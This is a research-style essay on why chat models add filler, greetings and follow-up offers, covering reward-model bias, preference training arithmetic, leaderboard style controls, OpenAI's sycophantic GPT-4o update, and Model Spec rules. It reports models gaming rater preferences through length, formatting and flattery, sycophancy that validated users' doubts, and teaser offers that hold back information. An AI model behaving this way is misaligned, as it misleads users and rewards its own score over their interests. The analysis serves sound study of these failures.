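In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive such styles are. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It correctly identified which model wrote a new reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given only the first token, it was right about half the time. GPT-4o's characteristic expressions included "certainly", "below is" and "overall", while Claude often began with "according to the text" or "based on the text". Of these, only "certainly" is clearly a pleasantry.

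Two further experiments showed that models inherit these styles from their training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These figures cover vocabulary, formatting and content as well as stock phrases, so they do not measure how much of the inherited style is filler.

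Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's phrases in this way. In the Google developer forum thread *Model keeps asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?"*, a user complained of getting that question after almost every reply. Another contributor said that several experimental Gemini models, including an early 2.0 Flash, opened with "Okay" whenever they agreed to a request, and blamed the models' later training. That explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without the training conversations. The same problem arises with OpenAI's models, which, starting with GPT-4.1, added personalised offers such as "If you want me to explore [specific detail] more, let me know!" Jiang and colleagues, who found the change by comparing replies across generations of models, could not tell whether OpenAI had intended it.

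## How preference training strengthens the habit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to use a phrase about as often as its example conversations do. Preference training can make the phrase much more frequent. If raters choose replies with a closing offer only slightly more often than replies without one, the tuned model may add the offer nearly every time. The arithmetic is simple, but there is much less evidence that raters favour closing offers, because most researchers have measured length, formatting or agreement with the user.

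### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start by collecting prompts with two or more replies each. People pick the reply they prefer, or another language model picks for them. The developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into chances of winning:

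P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two replies to the same prompt, and only the difference between them matters. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that reply's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

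Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies that differ only in whether they end with "Let me know if you need anything else!", and choose the one with the offer 60 times. The best fit is the score gap at which the formula gives 60%, which is log(60/40), or about 0.4. A reward model that learns this pattern will add roughly 0.4 to the score of any reply ending with the offer. The data don't record why raters made their choices, so a slight liking for politeness and a careless habit of clicking on the friendlier reply produce the same 0.4.

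### From a small preference to a common phrase

In the next stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without any restraint, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training aims to maximise

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

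KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model adds the offer to 20% of its replies, the offer is worth 0.4 reward, and β is 0.1. If the new model adds it to a share q of replies and is otherwise unchanged, the part of the objective that depends on q is

0.4q − 0.1 · [q log(q / 0.2) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.8)]

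The first term is the reward from the offer and the second is the penalty for using it more often than before. The total is highest when

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.4 / 0.1

The last term equals 4, so the best policy multiplies the odds of the offer by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 13.6, so the offer now appears in 93% of replies, even though raters favored it by only 60 to 40.

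The result depends heavily on the penalty. With β at 0.4, the share would rise only to 40%. The same arithmetic can also make a phrase less common. If raters chose the offer in 47 or 48 comparisons out of 100, its reward would be about −0.1. With β back at 0.1, its share would then fall from 20% to 8%.

The numbers are invented, but a β of 0.1 is realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used that value with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula and penalty, so in theory it has the same optimum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a real reward model may score the offer differently from one prompt to another.

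A reward model scores each reply together with its prompt, so it could learn to give a lower score to a reply that adds an offer of further help after a prompt such as "Reply with the city's name only." To learn this, it needs training comparisons in which people made such requests and chose the reply without the offer.

### Longer replies earn higher rewards

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase in models' output length after preference training to the reward models. Researchers had already noticed the increase, but many dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. The paper reports results for 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three kinds of comparison. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens for answers to general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical answers, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

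Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from length by sorting replies into groups of similar length and checking how much the reward rose within each group. For general questions, only 2% of the gain remained, so almost all of it had come from longer replies. The remaining share was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before training.

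They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length. On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. In conversations the figures were 64% and 63%. Even if the judges favour long replies, that can't fully explain these results. On the general questions, the length-rewarded model averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have improved the replies in some other way too.

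Attempts to break the link had drawbacks. When the researchers tripled the penalty for diverging from the starting model, answers to the general questions averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but the judges liked them less. Balancing the comparisons by length removed the reward model's bias toward long answers on those questions, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, much of what the original reward model had learned was that people choose longer answers.

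These models are old, and longer replies often do contain more useful information. A fairer test changes one feature of a reply and keeps the rest the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate that feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version as a plain one. Because both versions were rewrites, general changes in wording were less likely to distort the comparison. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

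The reward models chose the reply with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier reply 60.1% of the time. People chose lists about as often, so the models' preference for them is less of a concern. The bigger problem was jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority in over half the cases. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%. The features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

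Some of this probably came from the four reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one reply had a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have exaggerated.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs in which neither reply originally showed a given feature. They added the feature to the losing reply and kept that reply as the loser. This cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in scores on a general test of reward models. But most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not been scoring either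 of these features too highly, so the correction overshot.

For someone who wants a bare answer, the most worrying result is that reward models often predict people's preference for a simpler reply correctly only when they have memorised that comparison. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of the same comparisons, each leaving out some users, and tested how well it predicted a user's choice with and without that user in the training data. On unseen comparisons, the models leaned towards the longer or more complex reply. In one of the two datasets, the comparisons that depended most on memorisation included some where the winning reply was a single word.

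This suggests that a preference for brevity in one conversation carries over poorly to the next. The main experiments used a small model with 1 billion parameters, though a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The analysis also doesn't separate people who had asked for a short answer from people who simply liked one.

Bias in the reward model carries over to the language model. Zhang and colleagues showed this by introducing a formatting bias. They started with about 71,600 comparisons that contained no lists and added some in which a reply with a list beat the same reply without it. When the added comparisons made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. With the same share of comparisons favouring bold text, its preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

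The researchers then used a reward model biased towards both lists and bold text to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Before this training, 27% of its replies contained lists and 0.4% contained bold text. DPO on a single batch of replies raised these figures to 44.8% and 4.2%. The figures reached 55.6% and 26.9% when the model repeatedly wrote new replies, had them scored and trained on the results. Repeated rounds give the model more chances to find what raises its score, and adding bold text is much easier than improving an argument. A stock pleasantry is just as easy to add, so pleasantries should spread in the same way if a reward model gives higher scores to replies that contain them.

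### Rankings reward the same features

Developers also compete on public rankings, which depend on the same kind of judgment. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. AlpacaEval instead uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's replies to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. A feature that wins votes raises a model's rank whether or not it makes the answer better. Some votes also become training data. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues included comparisons from Chatbot Arena in their correction.

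On the original AlpacaEval, a developer could change a model's score by prompting it for more or less detail. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above that of an older GPT-4 it had previously tied.

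Their remedy is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributed to a result. For each comparison, it predicts

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length + prompt)

The logistic function is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models, and the third allows for some prompts being harder for the baseline. The length term flattens for large differences, so a reply that is already far longer gains little from another paragraph. After fitting the regression to past judgments, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what it would be if both models had written equally long replies.

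With this correction, GPT-4 scored 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed, a much narrower range than before. The concise answers still scored lower, perhaps because they left out content that the judge gave credit for. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Preference-trained open models fell the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that gave longer answers higher scores.

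Human voters have similar tastes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a "style control" for Chatbot Arena, the ranking the group ran at the time. Its regression gives each model a strength and adds coefficients for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of lists, the next largest. Once the regression accounted for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style control in that company's ranking too.

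These corrections do little about a pleasantry at the end of a long reply. LMSYS measures the length difference as (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two token counts, before putting it on a common scale. If "Let me know if you need anything else!" counts as nine tokens, adding it to a 200-token reply gives a difference of 9/409, or about 0.02, while adding it to the one-token reply "Canberra" gives 9/11, or about 0.82. If voters like the offer for its friendliness, a model that adds it to long replies will keep nearly all of the benefit. The regression also doesn't separate padding from substance, and LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality in ways its analysis doesn't capture.

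### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that training had made too eager to please. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

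One of the changes was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave in ChatGPT. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so it's impossible to tell from the incident how much the ratings contributed.

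A thumbs-up also applies to the whole reply, so a user who clicks it because the answer was right rewards any compliments and closing offer too. A side-by-side comparison has the same weakness, but both replies may contain the compliment, and then it doesn't affect the choice.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy specifically. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also pointed out that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

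Flattery and filler overlap, but they are different problems. "Great question!" is both, and deleting it leaves the answer intact. If the model calls a user's reckless investment idea brilliant, the flattery is the content of the answer, so a clean-up program can't remove it. The rollback shows that a reward for pleasing users can change how a model talks to millions of people in one update. OpenAI did not report whether greetings or closing offers became more common.

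### Evidence on pleasantries themselves

The evidence that preference training strengthens the habit would be much stronger if researchers had asked people to choose between versions of ordinary replies with and without a closing offer. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on opening pleasantries. They took 200 replies that began with an affirmation such as "Sure", removed it, and had seven preference models choose between the two versions. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the version with the affirmation, counting a tie as half a win, and includes the same measure for bold text as a contrast.

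| Preference model | Opening affirmation | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.75% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 85% | 99.25% |
| FsfairX | 59.5% | 95.5% |
| Pairwise-model | 47.75% | 97% |
| OffsetBias | 30.5% | 77.5% |
| ArmoRM | 28.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr | 21% | 37.5% |

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text. Three favoured the "Sure" preamble, three opposed it, and one had no clear preference. Training with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge would probably make the preamble more common, while training with ArmoRM would make it rarer.

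The preference data used to train each model may explain part of the split. In FsfairX's data, 5.6% of preferred replies had affirmative openings, compared with 5.2% of rejected ones. In Zephyr's data, the figures were 10.9% and 11.7%. GPT-4 had labelled Zephyr's data too, but it first scored each reply for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these specific criteria leave less room for style to affect the result.

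People seem to have a mild preference for such openings. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of winning replies and 6.45% of losing ones had an affirmative opening, so replies with one won about 53% of the time. If the opening itself caused that advantage, then by the earlier calculation, training with β at 0.1 would raise the share of replies with such an opening from 20% to about 46%. But these replies differed in many other ways, and the models that say "Sure" may have been better overall.

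LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), a later analysis of Arena votes, used a language model to rate the tone of the replies in each conversation. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The example of a very positive reply opens with filler ("A very specific and delightful question!") but continues with several paragraphs about James Dean and a dog. When the regression also accounted for length and formatting, the coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. LMArena, now called Arena, suggests that people may find neutral replies disengaged, especially in creative or open-ended tasks, but that explanation would not apply to someone who wants one word for a spreadsheet.

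The sycophancy test by Bharadwaj and colleagues also included some filler, such as an exaggerated reply that opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the sycophantic versions about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Commercial models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore be rewarding praise that people don't especially want. The rewrites added agreement as well as compliments, so the test doesn't show how often compliments alone were preferred.

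Studies from 2026 still mostly group pleasantries with other features. *BiasReducer* (2026) counts filler as "unnecessary verbosity", along with repetition and restating the question. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats exclamation marks as a separate bias, but these also appear outside pleasantries, though they often accompany them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) raises the possibility that reward models favour polite phrasing, but the analysis it describes is of length. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled the conversational purpose of sentences, but only for the first sentence of each reply, so their labels don't cover offers made at the end.

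The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest recent case. Beam's developers trained the model on tasks in which a simulated user held back some information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. It then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. This habit came from tasks that required questions rather than from raters who liked being asked them. The developers then added two automatic graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification. This made unnecessary questions less common.

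## Friendliness, follow-up offers and users' complaints

Companies leave some filler in chat models on purpose. Preference training can spread a stock phrase that nobody chose, but developers also decide how friendly an assistant should be. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of those decisions.

### What the polite words do

In 1923, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski coined the term "phatic communion" for talk that keeps people on good terms and conveys little or no information, such as remarks about the weather. A shop assistant who hands over a parcel with "There you go" is doing much the same, and "Sure, here it is:" is a written equivalent. It acknowledges the request, as is polite between people. Someone who asks a question aloud can't watch the reply appear on a screen, so a quick "Sure" also confirms that the system heard it.

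A sentence that looks like a closing offer may not be filler, because it can tell the user that the reply is incomplete. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks for changes throughout a file that is longer than the model's output limit. The recommended reply contains the first part and tells the user to write "continue" for the next. Without that sentence, the user might mistake part of the file for the whole.

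Offers also show people what the system can do. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. In the recommended reply, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice but offers to look up analysts' reports and make the case for and against buying, which a new user may not know ChatGPT can do.

Follow-up offers are probably most useful after a refusal. When a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, OpenAI wants the model to decline, mention legitimate ways to deal with the delay, and ask whether the user would like to hear more. OpenAI marks a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation.

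Offering more detail can make a reply shorter. In spoken conversations, a model with a long list of suggestions should give a short overview and ask whether the user wants more detail. If someone asks what to consider when planning a 30th birthday party, OpenAI prefers a reply that mentions a few things, such as the venue and the guest list, and offers a detailed list. It rejects a reply that goes through everything at once. Both replies open with "That sounds like a blast!", so OpenAI evidently didn't reject the second one for its friendly opening.

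The evidence that people value the polite words themselves is weaker. The Arena votes suggest at most a mild preference for them. Arena voters also judge one conversation at a time, so their votes can't measure whether a phrase like "Great question!" that pleases them once would irritate them if they read it thirty times a day.

### OpenAI's rule for people and programs

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024 and planned to use it as guidelines for the people who carry out preference training, so its examples could influence which replies those trainers favoured. In one example, a user wants help writing a Valentine's card to their husband. OpenAI preferred a reply that opens with "Sure, let's brainstorm" and asks about the couple's memories over one that simply writes the card.

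The draft also described a setting called `interactive`, which OpenAI was still building. With the setting on, as it was by default, the model would use markdown and a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. With it off, the model would use minimal formatting and output only the requested content. A developer whose program needed the single word "Canberra" could have turned the setting off and relied less on the model to infer the format.

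The October 2025 version no longer lists this setting. OpenAI wants the model to assume that it is talking to a person unless the request indicates otherwise. A developer can signal that it is not by supplying a JSON schema (a formal description of the required data) or by writing something like "just the code, with no formatting". The model should then "output exactly what the preceding message has asked for". In a chat, OpenAI encourages the model to ask whether the problem is solved or the user would like more detail. Closing offers in ChatGPT are therefore at least partly intentional.

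Which half of the rule applies can depend on a few words in the prompt. In OpenAI's main example, a developer asks for the HTML code for a web page form and adds the instruction "Respond with just the form, not the full HTML file, with no markdown formatting." OpenAI counts bare code as correct and a reply that puts "Sure!" in front of it as a violation. If the developer leaves out "with no markdown formatting", OpenAI reverses both judgments.

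The shorter message still includes "Respond with just the form", which OpenAI presumably takes to mean that the model shouldn't write the rest of the web page. Many developers would also expect it to rule out "Sure!" The model can therefore reply conversationally even when a request seems clear to its writer.

OpenAI wants its models to give a bare answer when a user or developer clearly asks for one. The rule about chat and programs is a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority in the Model Spec, so a user's or developer's instruction overrides it. In one example, a user asks whether to be nice to a friend and wants only "yes" or "no", and the recommended reply is "yes". Some of the recommended answers are plain even without such an instruction. For "What is the capital of Australia?", OpenAI approves "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", with no greeting or follow-up offer.

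The model may break the required format if every permitted answer would cause harm. In one example, a user demands a YES or NO on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either answer would reveal something private, so the model should decline in a sentence. A strict parser would reject that sentence, even though it is the response OpenAI wants.

Obeying a bare-answer request can also mean leaving out something useful. Another developer asks the model to add type annotations to a short piece of code and output only the result. The code should find the smallest number in a list, but a bug can make it return zero instead. OpenAI wants the model to leave the bug alone and not mention it. If a user asks for the same annotations in a chat, without asking for only the code, the recommended reply opens with an unnecessary "Here's the modified code:" and ends with a warning about the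 bug, which may be more useful than the annotations.

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 update mainly concerned teenage users. The 18 August 2026 update added guidance about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, removed advice for older models, and made a few other small changes. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule about chat and programs.

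### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic has been stricter about opening phrases, even in chat. Its published 2024 system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to avoid filler such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", and never to open with "Certainly". The 2025 prompt for Claude 4 told the model not to begin by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. Companies have little reason to ban a phrase their model rarely uses, so these instructions suggest that training had left Claude with both habits, but they don't show how well the bans worked.

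The two companies are closer on follow-up questions. Anthropic's Claude 4 prompt allowed them but advised against asking more than one in a reply.

These prompts apply to Anthropic's own chat apps. Developers who connect their software directly to Claude don't get them automatically and have to write their own instructions.

### ChatGPT's changing manner

OpenAI has adjusted ChatGPT's style many times, sometimes in opposite directions. In August 2024, it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted it could not say exactly how the replies differed. An update in January 2025 made the model use more emoji. Another update two months later made its replies slightly more concise, with fewer emoji.

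On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That could describe follow-up offers, but the release note gives no examples. OpenAI withdrew this sycophantic update within days. The withdrawal is little evidence of what people thought of the proactive replies, because the flattery was a much bigger problem.

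Adjusting reply length can have side effects too. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve reply length. The version had been in use for less than a week when automated monitoring found that it was triggering more content warnings.

The changes came faster in 2026. On 22 January, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then an everyday ChatGPT model, more conversational. It described this as a system prompt update in the title of the release note, so it seems to have changed the instructions without retraining the model. On 10 February, it announced that the model was now "more measured and grounded in tone" and more reliable at putting the most important information first.

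On 3 March, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3 and admitted that the older model's tone could feel "cringe". The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), compares replies from the two models. When asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 first reassures the user that they are "not broken". GPT-5.3 omits that line and gives a milder reassurance before discussing the city's dating culture.

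The comparison also shows how loosely people use the word "preamble". OpenAI mentions cutting "defensive or moralizing preambles", such as several paragraphs of caveats about what the model won't do in reply to a question about long-distance archery. Both models still begin with a pleasantry, telling the user that they can help.

In another pair of replies, GPT-5.2 introduces a poem about a retiring mailman with "Here's a compact poem with a quiet emotional punch:", while GPT-5.3 starts with the first line of the poem. OpenAI discusses only the quality of the verse. Leaving out the introduction also makes the poem easier to paste into a card, although GPT-5.3 adds a mailbox emoji after the last line.

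GPT-5.3 still ended answers with follow-up offers. In an example OpenAI published to show a better answer, the model responds at length to a question about the biggest baseball signing of the off-season, then offers to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected", which it calls an interesting signal about the sport's future. On 16 March, thirteen days after publishing the example, OpenAI released an update to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing. Its examples of such phrasing included "If you want…", which introduces the baseball offer, "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The company described the update as an improvement in "follow-up tone", which suggests that it wanted to reword the offers rather than remove them.

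OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, promising more natural conversation and fewer replies that were too long or had too many bullet points. In its July note about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI focused on coding, research and other complex work, and didn't mention conversational style.

The release notes give no figures for how often ChatGPT ended a reply with an offer before or after any of these updates. They are good evidence of what OpenAI thought needed fixing, but not of how much the model's behaviour changed.

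### A useful next step or a way to prolong the chat

People disagree about why chatbots make follow-up offers. A company can argue that the offers save users from having to work out what to ask next. Critics suspect they are meant to keep people using the product.

OpenAI's written policy, the Model Spec, supports the first account. OpenAI wants follow-up questions to serve the user's interests and "not merely to keep the conversation going". If a user thanks the model and adds "Talk to you later!", the model should say goodbye, and asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is a violation. But if the user only says thank you, the recommended reply includes almost the same question, because the user may not have finished.

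OpenAI also discourages some stock offers. In one example, a birdwatcher describes some small, quick birds. OpenAI marks a reply ending "Let me know if there are other birds you'd like help identifying!" as too transactional. It prefers a reply that suggests warblers or goldfinches and asks where the user has seen the birds, which could help to identify them.

Other approved questions are harder to defend. After explaining how apps agree on encryption keys, the model asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a program called Wireshark. The answer is complete without this question, though some people would enjoy the suggestion. Because the question is specific, it may also be harder to ignore than a stock offer, so it could prolong a conversation more effectively. OpenAI is more restrained about spoken replies. If someone asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are, the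 model should stop after answering and not ask what the user likes best about chimpanzees.

The teasers are the critics' best evidence. A line like "I can tell you these three things that…" advertises information that the user has to send another message to get. An offer can be a reasonable way to keep a reply short, as in the birthday example, but GPT-5.3's baseball answer was already long. If the quiet off-season was worth mentioning, the model could have explained it in a sentence.

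OpenAI has a commercial reason to encourage longer conversations, because people who use ChatGPT more are probably more likely to keep paying for it. But every extra reply also uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for, and users on a free plan don't cover that expense.

OpenAI denies that it trains its models for engagement alone. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes a little further, describing the same section as a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2025 version of that section mentions revenue and upselling but not time on site. The word "non-beneficial" leaves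 OpenAI to judge which extra time is good for the user.

Even if the commitment is sincere, a model can end its replies with teasers because training rewarded them, without pursuing any commercial goal. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and calls such cases serious bugs.

Models also add closing offers when their makers earn nothing directly from longer chats. Gemma 2 9B, for example, ended a reply with one even after Poddar and colleagues had told it to be brief. Anyone can run Gemma on their own computer, so Google gains nothing directly when a researcher sends it a second message. Google could have trained Gemma on conversations designed for a commercial chatbot, but the example shows that an offer need not benefit the company that trained the model. A slight preference among raters would be enough to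 make such offers common. Some users could not switch the offers off, but this does not prove the offers were intentional, since models fail to follow many other instructions.

Internal test results would be much better evidence of motive. The critics would be right if OpenAI had compared different endings, measured how long people kept chatting after each, and chosen the one that held them longest. Its release notes and posts about the Model Spec contain no such results. Politeness and rater preferences are enough to explain ordinary offers. The teasers are more suspicious because they hold back information and OpenAI had a commercial reason to like them, but the company also cut them back. There is no direct evidence that it introduced them to prolong use.

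### Tone settings and the cost of warmth

ChatGPT users who dislike the default style can choose a different base style and tone in the Personalization menu and adjust characteristics such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. This makes sense because some people enjoy a chatty assistant and others find it tiresome. But these settings control tone, which is only part of what a request for just the answer covers.

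Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on thousands of replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer tone. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original versions. They gave more incorrect facts and bad medical advice, and were more likely to support conspiracy theories. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness.

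The models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed largely the same, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. The researchers also trained models to be colder and did not see the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth rather than the extra training itself caused the errors.

Warmth in this study means much more than filler. The rewritten replies expressed care and validated the user's feelings, which can affect whether a model contradicts the user. Suppose a user writes that they have had a terrible day, but at least they know Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model could reply, "I'm sorry you've had such a bad day! The capital is actually Canberra, though," or "I'm sorry you've had such a bad day! And yes, it's Sydney." Both replies open with the same pleasantry, but the second is wrong, and deleting the pleasantry would not correct it.

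Some opening phrases could still contribute to errors, because a model generates each word partly based on what it has already written. A correction is less likely after "You're absolutely right!", while "Sure!" before a list of capitals barely constrains the list.

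## Why an explicit instruction does not always work

An instruction such as "Reply with the city's name only" makes a greeting or an offer of help less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Parikh's test of one-word answers, such an instruction worked almost every time. Researchers have tested some possible causes of the remaining failures, while others are plausible but untested.

### A lower probability, not zero

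The effect is easiest to calculate with log-odds. To get the log-odds of an event, divide the probability that it happens by the probability that it doesn't, and take the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means 50%, and the formula for converting back is

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Suppose a model ends a response with an offer of further help with log-odds of +1, which is a probability of 73%. A developer adds "Do not offer further help" to the prompt, which lowers the log-odds by 4.5 to −3.5 and the probability to 2.9%. Over 200 independent calls, the model will still add about six offers on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁰⁰, or about 99.7%. A developer who tries the new prompt only ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no offers and may conclude that the problem is solved.

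The same instruction leaves more filler when the model's habit is stronger. If an instruction lowers the log-odds of an offer by 4.5, a model that starts at +3 (95%) will still make one 18% of the time. A model that starts at −2 (12%) will make one only 0.15% of the time, so 200 calls will probably produce none.

These numbers are invented, but Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured a similar pattern. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to reply in one word without using that answer. When the answer's probability without the ban was below 20%, the model used the banned word in 5% of its replies. When the probability was 80% or more, it did so in 44%. The fitted curve is

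P(banned word appears) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀))

where P₀ is the probability without the ban. The curve predicts average rates well, but individual prompts vary widely around it. A ban on pleasantries should also be easier to follow than these bans. Rana's model had to find a substitute for the obvious answer, whereas a model told not to offer help only has to stop.

Real calls also differ from the invented example because failures cluster on certain prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B ten times on each of 541 prompts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The model met the requirements of 92.1% of the prompts in a standard single attempt and 85.6% in all ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 92.1% chance of success, only about 44% of the prompts would have passed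 all ten times. Most prompts therefore worked reliably, while a minority accounted for most of the failures.

### The same request in different words

The 541 prompts come from IFEval, a widely used test in which a program checks whether responses meet requirements such as a minimum word count or output in JSON. After correcting some faulty test cases, Dong and colleagues used a language model to write nine variants of each prompt. Three variants only reworded the prompt, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail such as the word limit or set a different task with the same requirement. A model got credit for a prompt only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants.

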